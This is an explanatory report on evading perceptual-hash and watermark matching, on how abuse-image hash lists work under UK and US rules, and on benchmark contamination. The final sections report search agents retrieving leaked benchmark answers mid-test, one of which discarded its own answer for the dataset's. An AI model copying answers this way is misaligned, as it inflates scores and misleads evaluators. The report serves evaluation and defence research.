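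Robust training adjusts the hashing network so that an altered picture gets nearly the same hash as its original. The developers repeatedly create altered pictures that the network gets wrong, then train it to correct those errors. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* describes this method for DinoHash and argues that it makes evasion extremely difficult, even for someone with full access to the network.

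In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) nevertheless evaded DinoHash in every test with an informed attacker. They allowed larger changes than the few grey levels per pixel that DinoHash's developers describe as typical, so the two results are compatible. Robust training did not protect the hash once attackers could make larger changes than it was trained to withstand.

Resisting the attacks in a test also doesn't show that a system will resist untested ones. Certified matching addresses this with a mathematical guarantee. CertPHash, a system from 2025, combines robust training with software that calculates how much a hash could change when an image is altered by up to a given amount. If the hash would still match in the worst case, no attack within that limit can evade detection.

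To use CertPHash, a platform has to train a new network and replace its existing hash. The guarantee is also narrow. In tests by Sun and colleagues, informed attackers evaded two CertPHash networks 94–95% of the time by making changes much larger than the guarantee covers.

### How DualShield works

Sun and colleagues designed DualShield to add this kind of guarantee to an existing hash without retraining it. The defence has one step before publication and another when someone uploads a picture.

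Before publishing a picture, the owner hardens it by using software to find a slight change that makes altered copies match it more closely, while unrelated pictures still do not match. The owner publishes only the hardened version and adds it to the list. Anyone who downloads the picture to disguise it has to start from a version that is harder to move past the threshold.

When someone uploads a picture, the platform adds random noise to both the upload and the listed picture, compares their hashes, and repeats this with fresh noise. In the tests, two pictures counted as a match if the majority of 100 comparisons matched. This method, called randomised smoothing, makes a weakness in the hash harder to exploit because the noise changes the pictures in ways an attacker cannot predict.

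The researchers tested each of eight learned hashes on 300 pairs of pictures. The informed attackers knew about the defence as well as the hash. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Informed attackers | Other attackers | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% | – |
| Smoothing only | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

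With both steps in place, informed attackers succeeded in 0.09% of tests at the lowest of three distortion levels, 4.6% at the middle level and 30.8% at the highest. Greater distortion also sharply reduced image quality, which the attackers were trying to preserve. Results varied between hashes too. Informed attackers never succeeded against the two CertPHash networks, but they succeeded in 1.0% of tests with HybridHash and 43.7% with SimDINO, two other learned hashes.

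The averages include C-PDQ, a CertPHash network that matched all 2,000 unrelated pairs at the study's threshold, with or without DualShield. A hash that matches everything cannot miss a copy, so the attackers' 0% success rate against it doesn't show that it resists attack, and it should be left out. Excluding it raises the average success rate for informed attackers from 11.8% to 13.5%.

The test for false matches is also too small to show whether a large platform could use the defence. Several hashes produced no false matches in 2,000 pairs, but a rate of one in a million would probably go unnoticed in a test of that size. The hypothetical service in the previous section makes 3 trillion comparisons a day, so that rate would give it 3 million false matches a day.

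Hardening can make a hash less tolerant of ordinary edits. SSCD, the copy-detection network, missed 0.5% of mildly edited copies before hardening and 23.6% after it, mostly copies that had been cropped or rotated. For DinoHash and HybridHash, hardening also left visible differences in the picture's texture, and a gentler setting would have given less protection.

### What a radius of 0.3 guarantees

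The certified radius is the size of the largest change for which the guarantee holds. To measure a change, Sun and colleagues put every colour value in the picture on a scale from 0 to 1, square the change in each value, add up the squares and take the square root. If *p* is the share of noisy comparisons that match and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the radius is

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, 84% corresponds to about one standard deviation and 97.7% to two.

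Suppose an attacker makes a change of size *d* to an upload. This shifts all the possible noisy versions of the upload by the same amount. In the worst case, the share that match falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ)

As long as *d* is smaller than *R*, this share stays above 50% and the majority result is still a match. The calculation does not depend on how the attacker chose the change, so it covers both known and future methods.

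The platform can only estimate *p*, which in the study took another 5,000 comparisons for each pair. Even if all 5,000 match, the true share could be as low as 0.001^(1/5000), or 99.86%, at the study's confidence level of 99.9%. That share corresponds to 2.993 standard deviations. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so the largest radius the test could certify was 0.2993.

Seven of the eight hashes have exactly this average radius. The figure of about 0.3 therefore reflects the amount of noise and the number of comparisons, and is of little use for judging which hash is strongest. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to about 0.36.

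A radius of 0.3 is tiny for a real picture. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, and a change of this size, spread evenly, would alter each by less than a tenth of a grey level. Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, so the guarantee there covers a change of one level in fewer than 6,000 values, less than 1% of the total. The invisible watermark that Kazempourradi and colleagues ranked highest for images typically changes a picture roughly ten times as much.

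The attacks in the DualShield tests were about 130 to 600 times the size of the certified radius, so the low success rates in the table are experimental results that the guarantee does not cover. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks could do better. Cropping, rotation and redrawing also fall outside the guarantee, since they normally change an image far more than shifting a few thousand values by one level would.

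### Pictures the defender did not publish

A stock agency can modify its photographs before selling them so that altered copies are easier to match. This doesn't help a hotline that receives an abusive image already in circulation, or someone who learns that a former partner has kept an intimate photograph, because someone else already has the unmodified original.

Smoothing is the only defence left for such pictures. With smoothing alone, informed attackers succeeded in 43.8% of the tests, less than half the rate without a defence. Attackers without inside knowledge succeeded in 18.0%, only slightly below the original 20.6%. The guarantee also weakened, with NeuralHash's average radius falling to 0.17. For more than a third of NeuralHash's pairs, smoothing could not guarantee a match even against a change of size 0.1.

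Smoothing also requires the listed picture itself, because the platform adds noise to the picture before computing the hash. Services such as StopNCII deliberately keep only a hash. The owner's device could compute hashes of many noisy versions in advance, but this would make the list many times larger. It would also violate the method's assumption that the listed picture gets fresh noise for each comparison.

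### Finding a redrawn picture

Learned copy-detection features can match pictures after much larger visible changes than perceptual hashes can. When Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped pictures to the middle 70% of each side, the perceptual hash PDQ never ranked the right original first among 98,985 pictures. The general-purpose network DINOv2 ranked it first in 91% of cases, and SSCD in 98%. Across all 35 kinds of alteration, at a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million pairs, SSCD recognised 71.2% of copies and PDQ 49.5%. These rates are for ordinary alterations, such as crops, rotations, filters and captions, and do not apply to pictures redrawn by a generator.

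Another test in the same benchmark is closer to generative editing. The researchers changed 1% to 25% of the area of each of 6,000 pictures, sometimes by having a neural network fill in the region. SSCD ranked the right original first for 97.9% of the edited pictures, DINOv2 for 93.4% and PDQ for 74.6%.

Even when the original ranks first, its score must pass the threshold to count as a match. SSCD's score passed for 99% of pictures with 1% of the area changed, but for only 33% of those with a quarter changed. A platform could therefore rank the right original first and still let the edited copy through.

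Image editors also differ in how much they alter a picture when asked not to change it. Hill (2026), in *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models*, asked six commercial editors to reproduce 200 pictures exactly, then used DINOv2 to compare the results with the originals patch by patch. For ordinary photographs, the average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) ranged from 0.06 with Qwen Image Edit to 0.37 with Stable Diffusion XL.

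Part of this drift comes from the experiment's input pictures, which carried faint changes designed to disturb networks of this kind. Hill also knew which original belonged to each output, so the distances do not measure how often a search would find the original. But they suggest that a detection rate measured with one editor may not hold for another.

### Comparing with a retained original

An investigator who has the original can test directly whether a suspicious picture derives from it. *EditTrack* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this by trying to repeat the edit. A captioning model describes both pictures, and the software turns the descriptions into an editing instruction. Each of several candidate editors then applies the instruction to both pictures.

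If one of the editors made the suspicious picture, using it to edit the original again should produce something very similar, and using it to edit the suspicious picture should change little. If the two pictures are unrelated, the editors should be unable to turn the original into the suspicious one. A small classifier decides whether the pictures are related, using six measures of similarity that cover layout, content and colour.

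EditTrack recognised 98.4% of edited photographs and 97.2% of edited artworks from five editors. It wrongly flagged 1% of 400 pairs in which neither picture came from the other, even though many of the 400 showed similar subjects or were frames from the same video. Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, recognised only about 10% of the edited pictures when asked to compare the pairs directly, though newer models may do better.

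EditTrack was less reliable for an editor that was missing from the training data. It still recognised 91% of that editor's pictures, but only with a looser threshold that also flagged about 22% of unrelated pairs. New editors appear often, so an investigator would have to keep the set of candidate editors up to date or accept many more false matches.

This method cannot replace a hash list. With five candidate editors, every comparison requires ten new images, so checking one upload against 300,000 originals would require 3 million. Even a false-match rate of 1% would produce about 3,000 false matches per upload. The method is better suited to a dispute over one artwork, or to checking a few possible matches from a faster search.

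Hill's results also show that keeping the original image helps identify which editor altered it. A simple method that used the original picked the correct editor out of the six 51.4% of the time, compared with 22% and 37% for two methods that used only the output. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

### Watermarks after editing

An image watermark hides a signal in a picture before release, so a detector can recognise the picture later without comparing it with the original. Jiang and colleagues tested WAM, a watermarking method that adds a faint pattern to an existing picture. The detector recognised only 65–66% of the pictures after AI editing, and the mark did not survive one of the five editors.

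Watermarks that shape the whole picture can last much longer. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. A latent watermark puts a hidden pattern in that noise, and the detector works backwards from the finished picture to look for it. Some versions can also watermark an existing picture this way.

*Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) tested eight of these watermarks with five editors. The edits followed ordinary instructions, such as replacing an object or changing the style, and did not target the watermark. The paper also measured detection after a further distortion, such as compression or blur. The table gives the lowest and highest average detection rates across the editors.

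| Watermark | After editing | After editing and a further distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| Four others | 100% | 99–100% |

After five edits in a row, Tree-Ring's detection rate had fallen from 98% to 6%, while five of the other watermarks were still detected 100% of the time.

The latent watermarks did much better than WAM, but the two studies used different editors and instructions, so the designs may differ less than their results do. Lee and Cho also set their detectors to flag about 1% of unmarked pictures. A service with 10 million uploads a day would get about 100,000 false detections daily at that rate, and a stricter setting would probably miss more of the marked pictures.

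Watermarks survive ordinary editing more easily than deliberate removal. Lee and Cho cite a proof that regenerating a picture can remove any watermark that changes the image only slightly. Watermarking also doesn't help with photographs that were already circulating without a watermark, as is usual for images on an abuse list.

If an owner can mark pictures in advance, a watermark and a fingerprint such as an embedding can each catch some altered copies that the other misses. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested both on the same ordinary alterations. The watermark identified 62% of the altered copies, DINOv2 embeddings identified 61%, and at least one of the two identified 69%. The combined figure would have been about 85% if their failures had been independent, but both tended to miss the same copies, such as those with large crops or screenshots. Replacing DINOv2 with the best copy-detection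 network raised the combined figure to 78%.

Watermarking can also interfere with fingerprint matching. Adding the watermark stopped 17.7% of images from matching their unmarked originals with SSCD fingerprints, compared with 0.3% with PDQ. An owner who uses both methods should therefore compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

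## Running a known-content list when variants are cheap

Even a perfect hash would find only copies of pictures that someone has already identified, so a hash list depends on people to find and assess material. It also depends on platforms to compare uploads with the list and act on matches. Easily generated variants can make each of these steps harder.

### From an assessed picture to a match

People decide what goes on the Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF) hash list. According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, an assessor views every image and video that IWF analysts find and records how severe it is, and a separate team checks the assessments. If an item shows child sexual abuse, software computes its hash. The IWF shares the hashes with member companies and adds them to the British government's Child Abuse Image Database, which supplies items and background information in return.

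At the end of 2025, the list held 3,224,085 hashes, 3,049,074 for images and 175,011 for videos. That is about ten times the size assumed in the earlier hypothetical, so a service like the one described there would get about ten times as many false matches with this list. In 2025, 54 members subscribed to the list, but a listed picture can still circulate on any service that doesn't check its uploads.

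StopNCII adds an image's hash to its list before anyone has assessed the image, because the image never leaves its owner's device. Ofcom's draft code calls a hash verified only if someone had determined, by the time it entered the database, that it came from intimate image abuse. Any other hash is unverified, and the platform should review the first upload that matches it. After that, the platform may take down further matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology. Otherwise, it should review them too.

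A provider that finds an unlisted abusive image should also try to have its hash added to the list, and one that finds a wrong hash should try to have it removed. Recognising a wrong hash can be difficult when nobody has the original picture. If a harmless beach photograph matches a listed hash only approximately, the listed picture may be a real intimate image that happens to resemble it. The code therefore lets a provider use such an upload to judge the listed hash only if it reasonably believes that the two hashes match exactly. Even then the provider could occasionally be wrong, since unrelated portraits can have the same hash.

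### New pictures and altered copies

A more tolerant hash or an embedding may still match an altered copy to its original on the list. But no threshold will catch a newly generated picture, which has no original there, until someone finds it, assesses it and adds its hash. This also applies to a new picture of a person who already appears on the list.

*AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains how generated images enter the IWF's hash lists. British law treats an AI-generated image as a photograph if it could pass for one, and the IWF adds such images to its main hash list. Drawings, cartoons and other unrealistic images are also illegal but go on a separate list. Assessors have to judge how realistic an image looks, but they do not need to prove which software made it.

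Generated images and videos are still few compared with the whole list, though video is growing quickly. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, including 3,440 videos, up from 13 the year before. Generated images made up 4,586 of the 449,298 images that the IWF recorded as abuse in 2025, or about 1%.

That share does not measure how well hash lists cope with variants. It covers only what the IWF found and recognised as generated, and its analysts report that such images no longer look distinctive. The count also does not separate entirely new pictures from altered versions of listed ones.

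Human assessment limits how quickly new entries can be added to a list. The IWF assessed 514,831 items in 2025, or about 1,400 a day, and 317,101 of them were new to the list. If someone made 1,000 variants of one picture and each needed its own entry, assessing them would take about 70% of a day's capacity. Variants that match the existing hash would not need this assessment.

### What the British rules require

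In its *Statement* (2026) of 18 May, Ofcom decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images. It judged the method effective based on evidence from services that already use it, and wants platforms to use a database at least as good as StopNCII's. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st June 2026* (2026) describes a "clear legal expectation" that services will use perceptual matching or demonstrably equivalent tools.

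The measure covers services at high risk of intimate image abuse if they are mainly pornographic, have more than 700,000 monthly British users, or store and share files. It also covers large services at medium risk. All these services should check publicly shared images and videos, including those already on the service when matching begins. They should check new uploads before users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards.

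For pictures, the code specifies perceptual matching, which at least covers resized and resaved copies. For video, a provider may use cryptographic matching if its database does not support anything better. Simply converting the file to another format then prevents a match, so someone could repost a listed video without a generator.

The code sets no minimum detection rate for altered copies and no maximum rate of false matches. Each provider has to balance the two, record its reasons and review the balance at least every six months. If a provider loosens the threshold to catch more variants, it has to review the first match with each unverified hash again, because the exemption for repeat matches applies only to the configuration that produced the original match.

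In its draft guidance on human review, Ofcom also asks providers to look for what their matching missed, for example by examining user reports and samples of undetected content. This is the right kind of evidence for judging the effect of variants, but Ofcom defines a missed match as illegal content that the technology was intended to detect "under its current configuration". A provider could argue that its technology was never intended to detect heavily redrawn copies and not count them as misses. Its reported miss rate could then stay low while more variants got through.

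On 9 September 2026, Ofcom opened an enforcement programme to monitor compliance with its 30 September deadline. Companies that break their legal duties risk fines of up to 10% of global annual revenue. They have the option of proving that other methods work equally well, so they could use tools that recognise redrawn pictures better than a perceptual hash does.

### "Identical copies" in American law

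The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) imposes a narrower duty to look for copies, which begins only when someone requests a removal. Within 48 hours of a valid request, a platform must remove the intimate image and "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The law covers both photographs and realistic AI-generated images of identifiable people.

Whether a variant is covered depends on how broadly "identical" is read. On a strict reading, it means the same file, and a cryptographic hash would be enough to comply. A looser reading would include a smaller or recompressed copy that looks the same to a viewer. Neither reading easily covers a picture with a new background. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the American law firm Orrick, lists this duty among the aspects of the law that remain uncertain.

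The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced these provisions since 19 May 2026 and can seek $53,088 per violation. In its guidance, the FTC tells platforms that they must find duplicates without waiting for the victim to report each one. But it only encourages them to use hashes to stop removed images from reappearing, and to share those hashes with StopNCII or, for images of minors, a similar American service.

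A victim can report an altered copy as a new intimate image, which starts another 48-hour period, but this leaves the victim to find the variants. The law protects platforms from liability when they remove apparently unlawful images in good faith, even if an image later proves lawful. This probably makes it safer for a platform to look for similar copies as well as identical ones, although the removal duty doesn't clearly require it.

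### The warning about terrorist content

Platforms also share hashes of terrorist propaganda. In 2023, the UN-supported initiative Tech Against Terrorism warned that generative AI could undermine this system. Its *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI* argues that AI-enabled variations of old and new content "could render these tools obsolete". Its *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* adds that one image or video could become thousands of variants, and that old propaganda could return in new versions.

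The evidence at the time was thin. The organisation had archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and extremist spaces, but it described their use as tentative. The archive shows that people in these spaces were making images with AI, but not how many of the items were variants of listed propaganda or whether any had got past a hash check.

Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?*, also found that extremists made only limited use of AI, and cautioned against assuming that they adopt a technology as soon as it is available. Cost, complexity and ideology also affect adoption, and an October 2023 study of the British far right had found no serious or sustained interest in using AI. Wells still treated the loss of hash-sharing as one of the more worrying possibilities. This is not really independent support for the warning, because the strongest phrases come from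 a Wired article on Tech Against Terrorism's findings.

The argument is also stronger for some hashes than for others. Wells writes that generative AI could change a file's hash without substantively altering the file. This is true of cryptographic hashes, but resaving the file has always changed those too. A variant avoids matching a perceptual hash only if it looks noticeably different or contains changes aimed at that particular hash.

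People could make enough variants to strain the system well before image generators were common. After the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook reported that it had removed about 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video in 24 hours, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked as users tried to upload them. Matching therefore stopped most copies, but roughly one in five got past the upload check. The company eventually identified over 800 visually distinct versions, which was still few enough for staff to add to a list.

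A common reply to the warning is that most recirculated material is unaltered. The best-known figures come from Facebook's review of the child exploitation content it had reported to American authorities in October and November 2020. More than 90% was the same as, or visually similar to, content it had reported before, and copies of six videos accounted for over half. This is good evidence that a list with few entries can stop a large volume of material.

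The figure is weaker evidence that people leave the material unaltered, because "visually similar" includes edited copies and a company that finds content largely by matching will mostly find content that matches. It also predates cheap image generators. A better measurement would take illegal uploads found in some other way, such as through user reports, and count how many were variants of listed items. Neither Tech Against Terrorism nor Facebook provides that count, so the size of the problem remains uncertain.

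Regulators have meanwhile extended the use of lists. In November 2026, Ofcom added to its *Statement* (2025) a recommendation that service providers use hash matching for terrorism content. Ofcom evidently does not consider the tools obsolete three years after the warning, but this policy judgement is little evidence of how many variants get through.

### Cleaning a training set

Hash lists can also keep abusive images out of the training data for image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit of LAION-5B, a collection of links to more than five billion captioned web images. Thiel used scores from an automatic content filter to narrow the search, then compared the remaining images with lists of known abuse material, using both PhotoDNA and cryptographic hashes. The comparison found hundreds of known items.

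The audit also used two methods to find items that were on no list. One searched for images whose embeddings were close to those of known items, and the other used a classifier, a model trained to recognise a category of content. These methods can only suggest candidates, so outside organisations with the legal authority to handle such material had to verify them. The audit identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000 of them. Thiel considered the total a significant undercount, partly because hash lists are incomplete and many of the linked images had already gone offline.

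LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the collection, withdrew it and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 from Thiel's audit, by comparing the collection with lists of links and image hashes from the IWF, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Stanford. This method did not require LAION to download or view the images. But an image that none of these organisations had identified would have stayed in the collection, and the cleaning could not change models that developers had already trained on the original.

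A known-content list works better on training data than as an upload check. Most images in a web crawl are there by accident and haven't been altered to pass a developer's filter. False matches also do little harm in training data, so a developer can use a much looser threshold than a platform can. The IWF asks developers to screen training data with its hash and link lists. The benefit still depends on repeating the check as the lists grow, because a crawl may contain images that analysts identify only later.

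### Looking for images that no list contains

A classifier detects what a picture shows without needing an earlier copy, so it can flag a newly generated image the day someone uploads it. It may also flag a redrawn version whose hash no longer matches. In November 2026, Ofcom decided to recommend such technology for previously unidentified child abuse images. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the measure covers large platforms and only content that users share publicly. It would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves.

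A classifier makes more errors than matching against a list. Suppose 200 of a service's 10 million daily uploads are abusive images that no list contains. A classifier that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everything else would find 160, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless images. Only one flag in 64 would be correct, and reviewing every flag at a minute each would take about 169 hours a day. These rates are invented, but false flags are a problem whenever the target is this rare. A match with a verified hash gives a reviewer more evidence, because someone has already assessed the original.

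The law also makes classifiers hard to build and test. In most countries, possessing child abuse images is a crime, so an ordinary developer cannot collect examples for training. Companies have to work with the few organisations that may lawfully hold them, or train on related material and hope the classifier also works on abuse images. Outside researchers face the same obstacle when measuring error rates, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel did when they sought an independent test of their PhotoDNA results.

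Some facts that make an image illegal may not be visible in it. A classifier can recognise that a picture is intimate, but not whether the person in it agreed to its publication. StopNCII's list can supply that information, because the people pictured submit hashes of images they do not want shared. Similarly, the IWF can request the removal of a picture of an older teenager only if it is certain that the person is under 18, and it sometimes relies on police information about identified victims to establish this.

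A platform can check uploads against the list first and run a classifier on the rest. Reviewers examine the images the classifier flags, and the platform adds the hashes of those they confirm to the list. The list can then catch ordinary copies of those images, so the classifier is needed only for other new material and for variants that have changed too much to match.

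## Designing an evaluation that does not depend on finding copies

Developers cannot reliably find reworded test questions in their training data, so evaluators have good reason to design tests whose scores remain informative even when such copies exist. They can do this because test questions are replaceable. A platform still has to look for copies of an abusive picture, since every copy does harm.

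### Five routes to an inflated score

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), which is unrelated to the online summary of the same name, classifies contamination by the remedy that fails to stop it. Its definition of contamination covers any route by which information about an answer reaches the model, other than through the ability the test is meant to measure. The training cutoff in the table is the date when a model's training data end.

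| Type | Example | Gets past | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A web crawl collects a test question, or a paraphrase of it | Checks for shared wording | Keep the questions private |
| Derivative | A private genetics test draws on published case reports that are in the training data | Private questions | Track sources; ask questions that combine several of them |
| Temporal | A model has to predict which gene causes a disease, but its training data report the discovery | Control of sources, which predate the discovery | Ask about outcomes unknown at the training cutoff |
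| Distributional | New word problems follow a pattern so familiar that the model can skip the intended reasoning | Questions written after the cutoff | Alter or regenerate questions and compare scores |
| Acquired | An agent finds the answer online during the test | Every remedy applied to training data | Isolate the test and review transcripts |

A private test blocks only the direct route into training data. This includes deliberate rewording, because nobody can paraphrase a question they have never seen. But a programmer may still happen to write the function that a test asks for. Angulo and colleagues class such natural duplicates, including those that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data, as distributional.

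### What published scores leave out

Angulo and colleagues also audited how well evaluators report on these risks. Two coders who had not helped design the categories read 41 system cards, benchmark papers and reports by outside evaluators, and recorded what each disclosed about the first capability score it reported. Of the 38 documents in the final results, none covered all five types, and only 5% fully described a control against direct contamination. In 21 documents, the model could have accessed outside information during the test, but only one of these fully described a control against that.

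Using the first score in each document makes the documents comparable, but a system card that reports dozens of tests may describe better controls for a later test than for the first.

The two coders often disagreed. The audit measured their agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here, *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The audit's version also gives partial credit for near misses. Across the eight items that the coders judged in 29 documents, the median kappa was 0.21. When one coder judged five documents a second time, the two attempts had an agreement of 0.84.

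Kappa can be low simply because almost every answer is the same. Suppose one coder marks all 29 documents as silent on a topic and the other marks only 23. They agree on 79% of the documents, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. This explains the low values for derivative and distributional contamination, which hardly any document mentions, but not the result for acquired contamination, where the coders agreed on only 55% of documents and often differed over whether the category applied at all. The audit's percentages are therefore rough, but its general conclusion is probably right, since 60% of all entries recorded no disclosure.

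The team proposes publishing every score with a short record of the controls against each type. "Unknown" is a valid entry because an outside evaluator usually cannot check a closed model's training data.

### Private questions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends privately written tests such as GDPval, for which experts write tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

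Testing a model through a company's online service also means sending the company the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning test on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic insisted on retaining data from the model's use, and the foundation did not want to hand over its questions. Keeping a test private can therefore mean having no score for a leading model.

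Keeping the questions private also makes mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't check whether a question is ambiguous or its answer wrong. They have to trust the test's owner. A sensible compromise is to publish a small sample of questions for inspection and never use them for scoring.

### Questions newer than the model

A model cannot recall the outcome of an event that happened after its training cutoff. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies this idea to search agents, models that look for information online over many steps. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built.

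The researchers wanted to know how much search agents rely on what they already know. Without search tools, one model correctly answered 44.5% of the questions on BrowseComp, an older test of the same kind, in at least one of four attempts. No model exceeded 2% on the new questions without searching. With search tools, the agents scored 25–40 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. The researchers report that people needed about as much effort on both tests, so greater difficulty probably does not explain the drop.

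Such questions take a lot of work to produce. Professional annotators wrote them, and separate reviewers checked every answer and looked for other possible answers. Three more people attempted each question, and the team dropped any question that at least one of them solved within 30 minutes. If all three used the full half hour, this check alone took about 500 hours for the questions the team kept.

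The protection also expires, because a model trained a year later may know the facts. The team has also put the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, where search agents have found leaked answers to other tests. New facts do not guarantee a new kind of problem either, since an arithmetic question about yesterday's football results may need the same steps as thousands of older ones.

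### Regenerated questions and growing pools

Software can produce new questions much more cheaply than people can. The question about the farmer's sheep could become a template with 50 names, 50 kinds of goods and 100 starting numbers, giving 250,000 questions. A model that had memorised the answer "8" would fail most of them, but one that had learned to take two thirds of the starting number would solve them all without understanding anything else about fractions.

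Angulo and colleagues recommend that evaluators choose a set of changes to the questions before scoring, such as new names and numbers or irrelevant extra clauses, and report scores on the original and changed questions with their uncertainty. This is a form of performance-gap test, so it has the same weaknesses.

They also treat generating new questions with a published generator as a remedy for distributional contamination. This seems too optimistic if developers can train on the generator's output. The gains on MuSR, for example, extended to mysteries with no duplicate in the training data, so a fresh set from the same generator would probably not have exposed those gains. Keeping the generator private would make such training harder, but outsiders could no longer produce their own questions to check a score.

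Spiesberger and colleagues suggest benchmarks that draw questions at random from a growing pool, but they did not test the idea. Random selection alone does not help much. If 200 of 1,000 questions have leaked, a random sample will on average contain 20% leaked questions. But growing the pool by 9,000 questions would reduce that share to 2%, provided the training data contains no equivalents of the new questions.

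Every test then exposes part of the pool. After ten independent draws of 200 questions from a pool of 10,000, a company would have seen about 1,830 questions, or 18%. Testing models on different samples also makes comparisons less precise. For a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, the standard error on 200 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points. The difference between two such models tested on separate samples has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a lead of 5 points could easily be chance. Evaluators can reduce this error by giving both models the same newly drawn sample.

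### A second test from the same field

A control benchmark tests a similar ability with different questions. Comparing a model's gains on the control with its gains on the target benchmark can help reveal shallow generalisation. Spiesberger and colleagues advise choosing a control on which the model already scores well above chance.

Their experiment with semantic duplicates of MBPP, which used HumanEval as the control, shows how to interpret the two gains together. The table gives the gains in percentage points. The standard error of accuracy on MBPP was 3.4 points both before and after training, and on HumanEval it was 3.9 points before and 3.7 points after.

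| | Gain | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, unseen half | 7.2 | √(3.4² + 3.4²) = 4.8 | −2.2 to 16.6 |
| HumanEval | 11.7 | √(3.9² + 3.7²) = 5.4 | 1.2 to 22.2 |
| MBPP gain minus HumanEval gain | −4.5 | √(4.8² + 5.4²) = 7.2 | −18.6 to 9.6 |

The last row is the relevant one for shallow generalisation. The control improved more than the target, which suggests that the training taught the model something useful about programming in general. But the interval also includes a target gain nearly 10 points larger than the control gain, so the experiment is largely inconclusive. Four times as many questions would halve the width of the interval. Comparing results question by question would probably narrow it too, because the model answered the same questions before and after training, which the calculation above does not take into account.

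The same calculation for one of the MuSR experiments gives a difference of 20 points, with a narrower interval of about 8 to 32. This result is less decisive than it looks because the control was close to chance, which makes the comparison worse.

A control can also fail if developers trained on it too, because both scores then rise and the gain looks general. The more closely a control resembles the target, the more likely duplicates of one are to help with the other. Several controls that resemble the target to different degrees would be more informative than one.

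### Finding the answer during the test

None of the designs above helps if an agent can look up the answers. Evaluations increasingly give models access to the web or a computer, so even a benchmark newer than the model offers no protection once its answers are online.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks. For about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer but then replaced it with the one in the dataset. Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, this would change the overall score by at most about half a point, which can still matter when leading models have similar scores.

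In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more leaks in medical tests, whose questions often circulate on exam-preparation sites. Their main agent found both the question and its answer for 24% of the questions they used from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance-exam questions, but for at most 3% of the questions in the two largest other tests. The agent answered about 95% of the leaked MedMCQA questions correctly, compared with 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaks raised its total score by about 2.5 points.

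The study's headline figure, score inflation of up to 4% on part of Humanity's Last Exam, is less convincing. It matches the difference between the agent's overall score and its score on questions where the search results contained no suspicious addresses, and those questions may have been harder. The agent found a leaked answer for only 3 of the 149 questions. Those answers could have added at most 2 percentage points to its score, unless the detector missed other leaks.

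Frequent leakage can also have little effect on a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a US medical exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it.

### Blocked sites, isolation and transcripts

Evaluators often give agents a list of sites they may not visit. Because the list works on addresses, it can block every copy on a listed site, however heavily reworded, but not a paraphrase on an unlisted forum, question bank or page of lecture notes. Han and colleagues point out that even a dataset with restricted access can leak when a user re-uploads it elsewhere. Restricting searches to pages older than the benchmark also lowered the agents' scores on two of the three tests, which suggests that newer pages had helped. But that filter relies on page dates, which are sometimes missing.

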